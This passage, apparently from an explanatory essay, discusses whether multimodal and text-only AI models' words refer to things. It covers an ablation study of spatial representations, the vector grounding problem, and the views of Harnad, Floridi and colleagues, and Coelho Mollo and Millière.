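In a 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task that involves following written directions, but raised it by 5.6 points on a task about combining "true" and "false" with logical words. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Performance also fell on written problems about rotating objects, folding paper and taking another person's viewpoint. So some multimodal models seem to use a representation connected with vision when they reason about space from text alone.

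It is less clear that the models learned this representation from vision. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered its score on the directions task by only 2 points. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so there is little reason to expect a direction in one network to mean anything in the other. The Qwen models allow a fairer comparison because the multimodal versions were built from text-only ones. The text-only versions already showed a selective effect of 18.5 to about 34 points. Training with images strengthened a representation that the models had already learned from text.

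Two of the models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, use separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Removing the direction associated with generating images caused the selective damage. The understanding pathway also contained spatial information, but removing its direction harmed performance more generally. Barsalou's theory predicts that thought reuses the perceptual system, whereas these two models seem to rely more on what they learned for generating images. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the models form an internal picture, and their experiment couldn't show it, since a direction can carry spatial information without being laid out like a scene.

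## Whether association with images and sounds gives words reference

Suppose a model is given the spoken word "dog" and four photographs, and reliably picks the one of a dog. It works with new voices and breeds, though it sometimes picks a wolf. Several of the speech–image models described earlier come close to this. Such a model can recognise dogs, but philosophers disagree about whether "dog" refers to dogs for the model itself or only for the people who built it and use it.

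### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern form of the question the vector grounding problem. The problem is to explain how lists of numbers, which a network transforms by arithmetic, could refer to things in the world independently of how people interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate it with a 2020 story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It may use "coconut" just as they do, but it doesn't seem to mean anything by the word.

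Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the castaways may never notice the switch. This weakens the story as an argument, because it now rests entirely on the intuition that the messages are meaningless.

Suppose captioned photographs also travel along the cable. The octopus could then match "coconut" with pictures of coconuts, much as the dog model does with dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière would call this *sensorimotor* grounding, a link between words and sensory representations inside one system. They distinguish it from *referential* grounding, which links a representation to the thing it represents. People also use "grounding" for links between words, for speakers' agreement about what they are discussing, and for links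 to a store of facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the vector grounding problem. The embedding of a dog picture is itself a representation, so linking a word to it doesn't explain what links the embedding to dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for logical words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely of the inferences it allows, in which case a network could learn it from text alone.

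### Harnad's requirement of action

In the blog post *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad replied that by grounding he had meant the ability to recognise and handle things in the world. "Apple" is grounded for someone who can do this with apples. A learner needs this ability for only a small share of words and can learn the rest from definitions, but a system that has only words can't ground the first ones.

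In a reply to Floridi and his co-authors in December 2025, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad explains why pictures and recordings don't fill the gap. His argument has two premises:

1. A system grounds its first words by trial and error, with feedback from doing the right or wrong thing with the things they name.
2. A system that only receives inputs and names them can't do anything with those things.

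By this standard, "dog" is not grounded for the dog model. The standard is stricter than the one in Harnad's 1990 paper, which set out to explain how people tell horses apart and name them. The dog model can do some of this with dogs, but it can't stroke them, feed them or keep out of their way.

Harnad's standard is a robotic version of the Turing test. A machine passes the usual version if nobody can distinguish its conversation from a person's. To pass the robotic version, it must also interact with the things it talks about in a way that nobody can distinguish from a person's. Harnad accepts that language models pass the usual version, but says they cheat by using a vast collection of text as crib notes. Therefore, no conversation with a model could count against his view.

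The first premise is open to doubt, because some children born with severe paralysis learn to understand speech although they have handled very little. Harnad could reply that they still direct their gaze and get reactions from other people. But if that counts as action, choosing a photograph and being corrected might count too, and a version of the dog model could do both. He would have to explain which actions count. Perhaps they are the ones whose success depends on the real animal, such as offering a hand to a wolf, which may teach a robot something it could not learn from captions.

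Coelho Mollo and Millière object that most people have had no contact with enriched uranium, yet their word "uranium" refers to it because other people passed the word on. A model might get its words in the same way. Harnad replies that people learn such words through other words they have already grounded, while a model has no grounded words to build on. Both sides accept that reference can pass from speaker to speaker, but they disagree about whether the receiver needs grounded words of its own. Harnad even allows that a language model, like a dictionary, can ground new words for a person without having any grounded words itself.

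### Whether models borrow their meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also deny that models have grounding, but for a broader reason. People connect "dog" with dogs by seeing and touching them, and by answering to other speakers for what they say about them. A language model receives only what people have produced. It learns patterns in how people describe the world, and people then interpret its output. They argue that models therefore circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text that people have already grounded. Harnad accepts most of this but thinks "cheat" is more accurate than "circumvent".

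Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to photographs, which they count as human content because people make them with cameras. On their view, the dog model has richer material to borrow from than a text-only model, but no more contact with dogs.

They present the argument as a diagram in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. An arrow labelled "experience" runs from people to the world, but no such arrow starts from the model. The arrow from the model's output to claims about the world stands for a human reader. The diagram makes their position clear but doesn't prove it, since a critic would draw an "experience" arrow from the model too.

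Floridi and colleagues' case is weakest for photographs. A writer has to know what a dog is to describe one, but light from the dog determines the pixels in a photograph even if nobody is behind the camera. A photograph therefore isn't already grounded in the way a caption is. Floridi and colleagues reply that even a robot processes digital representations of its surroundings and has no experience of them. But a retina also turns light into signals. If the important difference is conscious experience, they need a further argument that reference requires consciousness. They accept that it is contentious whether a machine with a much closer sensory and motor connection to the world could one day ground its words.

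Coelho Mollo and Millière have a more general answer to the charge of borrowing. A model's dependence on people explains how its states came to be about dogs, but it doesn't show that they are about dogs only when someone interprets them. Similarly, a student who learned about uranium from a teacher can think about uranium without the teacher present.

### Reference through causes and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their own answer from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. They set two conditions for an internal state to refer to dogs:

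1. The state carries information about dogs, through some chain of causes, and the system uses that information.
2. The state has the *function* of carrying this information, because evolution or learning selected it for doing so.

The first condition is easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, so a system can use smoke to detect fire. Text carries information about dogs because people who have dealt with dogs wrote it.

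The second condition is harder to meet. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. Training a network to predict the next token doesn't obviously give it any function beyond language, since the measure of success is whether it predicts the right token.

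Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about what happens after that training, when chatbot developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. When the judges prefer accurate answers, the model's success depends on facts about the world. Training then preserves internal states that help the model get facts right, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. If this is correct, a text-only chatbot can refer to dogs, so images are not necessary for reference.

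Jumbly Grindrod objects that this further training is too minor to make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether it has meaning, since simple animals have states that represent things and a complex machine might have none. This is a good reply to Grindrod, but another problem is that judges can reward only what they *believe* to be accurate, so training might select states for agreeing with the judges.

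They argue more cautiously that predicting tokens may sometimes be enough by itself. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written records of games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found that its internal states recorded who held each square. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in those states, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board. Tracking the board improved its predictions, so training would tend to preserve those states. But Othello has fixed rules and few squares, and most of what people write about is much less orderly.

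### Why images might not be enough

The dog model meets the first condition at least as well as a chatbot does, because the causal chain from a dog to a photograph is short. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it meets the second. A model such as CLIP learns to match each picture with the caption that came with it. They argue that nothing in that task clearly selects for states that track the world beyond what the matching requires, so images are not sufficient for reference either.

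It is fair to ask why Othello-GPT should do better, since tracking the board helped it predict moves and tracking dogs surely helps a model match photographs with captions about dogs. The contrast with human judges is also weaker than it seems. For the Places dataset, people were asked to describe photographs aloud, so they were presumably trying to say what was there. A model that learns from these descriptions gets a signal that depends on the world much as a judge's verdict does.

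But when a caption is true of two photographs in a batch, the contrastive loss still pushes it away from the one it didn't come with. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that the standard is matching rather than accuracy, although such cases may be too rare to decide what the model's states are for.

They apply the same reasoning to models that join an image encoder to an existing language model. If the language model's words already refer, the combined system inherits that reference, and connecting the image encoder adds only sensorimotor grounding. This reasoning fits Flamingo, whose language model stays fixed while the system learns to use images. It fits LLaVA less well, because training LLaVA to answer questions about pictures also changes its language model.

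Giving a language model a robot body does not by itself change what its words refer to either. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out, but success or failure never changes the language model. Models such as OpenVLA do learn from images, instructions and actions together. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat newer systems of this kind as the most interesting cases, because training preserves some internal states for their role in choosing actions that change the world as intended.

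This brings them closer to Harnad, who also thinks feedback from action matters. But Harnad wants a robot that approaches the full range of human abilities, while they could accept a machine that refers to very little. Training a robot on actions doesn't guarantee that its words gain anything, either. When the arrangement of objects always revealed the task, OpenVLA-OFT's training selected states for tracking the objects, and the words played almost no role.

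### What makes calling a wolf "dog" an error

A theory of reference has to explain how a system can be wrong. Suppose the dog model picks the right picture for 98% of dogs but also classifies 20% of wolves as dogs. If "dog" meant whatever triggers the model's response, it would mean "dog or fairly dog-like wolf", and the model would never make a mistake. Information alone therefore can't explain error, so Coelho Mollo and Millière add function to the account. A state can have the function of tracking dogs and fail at it, as a heart can fail to pump.

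The verdict then depends on exactly what the function is:

| What the model's "dog" state is supposed to track | Response to a wolf that people recognise | Response to a wolf that people mistake for a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Error | Error |
| Pictures that people would caption "dog" | Error | Correct |
| Animals that look like dogs | Correct | Correct |

Training on captions fits the second row best. If caption writers mistake a wolf for a dog, the model lowers its loss by making the same mistake. Human judges who share the mistake would also reward the model for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that people are usually right about dogs, so dogs mostly explain the state's success. That is plausible, but it would apply equally to the caption-trained model and the chatbot. It also doesn't rule out the second row, because dogs and pictures captioned "dog" nearly always coincide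 in training.

In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about fixing exact contents as misguided, since they see theories of representation as scientific explanations. This seems reasonable for an edge detector but is less satisfying here, because whether the model made a mistake depends on which row of the table is right. The true content may not even be in the table. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could have partly "alien" contents that match no human concept. The "dog" state might track something like furry animals photographed near people, in which case the mistake would be ours for translating it as "dog".

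Floridi and colleagues measure error against human sources. For a question *h*, let *P*(human) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable content, and *P*(AI) the set that people read into the model's answer. The answer is sound if

*P*(AI) ⊆ *P*(human)

which means that every claim in the answer is also in the human set. If the sources call the animal a wolf and the model calls it a dog, the condition fails, and Floridi and colleagues call the result a hallucination. If the sources are themselves mistaken and call it a dog, the model's answer is sound but false. They accept this consequence, and it makes the measure useful for checking a chatbot against company documents. But it only tells people when to distrust an answer. It leaves open whether anything is an error for the model, which is what they would expect if the model means nothing by its words.

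Harnad's theory explains this case most clearly, because the robot does the wrong thing with the wolf and suffers the consequences. It works less well for words such as "uranium" or "yesterday", because misusing them may never lead to a failed action.

### Meaning as use and meaning as structure

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use, and holds that using a word meaningfully means following the norms for its use. Floridi and colleagues describe him as arguing that training on human feedback brings models into practices governed by such norms. On this view, calling a wolf "dog" is an error because competent speakers would correct it, and explaining the error doesn't require a hidden link between an internal state and an animal.

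Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within these practices but models don't take part in them. A speaker who says "That's a dog" makes a commitment, can give reasons for it and is responsible if the claim is wrong, whereas a model that receives a low reward only has its parameters adjusted. A defender of Gubelmann's view could point out that chatbots also give reasons and withdraw claims when challenged. Floridi and colleagues would say that this only imitates commitment, because real commitment presupposes conscious agency. Gubelmann's view doesn't depend on that premise, so the disagreement is partly about what following a norm requires.

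If meaning is use, the dog model is a worse candidate than a text-only chatbot for meaning something by "dog". Recognising dogs is only a small part of using the word, and the model makes no claims, draws no conclusions and can't respond to a correction in conversation.

The representational alignment hypothesis, which Ramidi and Scharp set out in 2026, holds that patterns of co-occurrence are enough for meaning if they have the right causes. For example, "dog" often occurs near "bark" and "lead" because dogs bark and people walk them on leads. Anders Søgaard made the related suggestion that matching a language model's word embeddings with a vision model's embeddings of objects would be progress on the grounding problem. Eichholtz (2023) criticises this proposal in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*.

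Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to sensorimotor grounding applies to Søgaard's proposal, because both sets of embeddings are representations. Structure also doesn't pick out one set of things. On Putnam's imaginary planet, the word "water" would have the same neighbours as ours but refer to a different liquid. Ramidi and Scharp's requirement of the right causes deals with both problems, since water caused the pattern in our language and the other liquid caused the pattern in the language of that planet. But causes alone don't explain error. Some wolves that people mistook for dogs also helped to cause the pattern around "dog", so we still need to explain what makes them the wrong causes.

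### Reference without understanding

Farkaš and colleagues doubt that multimodal models can reach deep understanding, because the models don't learn simple concepts first. This doubt could be justified even if a model's words refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some states are about things in the world, and say that this doesn't amount to understanding, knowledge or a mind. An edge detector represents edges without knowing what an edge is. One reader of their blog post objected that people also select a simple controller's states because they guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such states have content too, because on their view having content is a modest achievement.

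A critic of Farkaš and colleagues could say that the order of learning shouldn't matter if two systems end up with the same abilities. Their best reply would be that the abilities will differ, because a child who has pushed, dropped and chased things can work out what a dog will do in situations no caption describes. Robots that learn by acting can now test this prediction.

Harnad also holds that understanding involves feeling, which no ability can guarantee. In *Language writ large*, he says that it *feels like something* to understand "the cat is on the mat". He thinks that even building a machine that passed the robotic Turing test would not explain why understanding comes with a feeling.

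### What experiments could settle

Experiments can determine what a model's "dog" state responds to. Researchers could show the model wolves on sofas and dogs in snowy forests, to separate the animal from its usual background. They could then alter the state, as others did with Othello-GPT, and check whether the model starts picking cats. Wu and colleagues took a step in this direction when they switched off the attention heads that carry information about a scene to the next word. Such experiments test Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition and part of the second, since a state that the model never uses can't have been selected for its usefulness.

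An experiment could also test the value of action. Two robots could receive the same images and words, but only one would choose its own actions and learn from the results. If that robot became much better at applying words to new things, the result would support Harnad's emphasis on trial and error. If the two did equally well, he could still say that neither comes close to human ability, or that only the robot that acted had grounded its words. The second reply would make action part of the definition of grounding, so no result could count against it.

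Floridi and colleagues accept the mechanism that Wu and colleagues found, but respond that it links words to pixels, which are still representations that people made. Since they say the same about a robot's sensor data, no discovery inside a network of the current kind would persuade them that its words refer. They disagree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about whether a causal link through a camera or another person can be enough for reference, and the answer depends on what one takes meaning to be.

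Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, tests on a finished model cannot fully settle whether its words refer to anything. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting values happen to be identical to the values of a trained one. The two networks would pick the same photographs, make the same mistakes with wolves and respond identically to every intervention. But in their view only the trained network's states refer to anything, because only they have a history of selection. Someone who thinks that meaning depends on what a system can do would say that both networks refer to dogs or that neither does.
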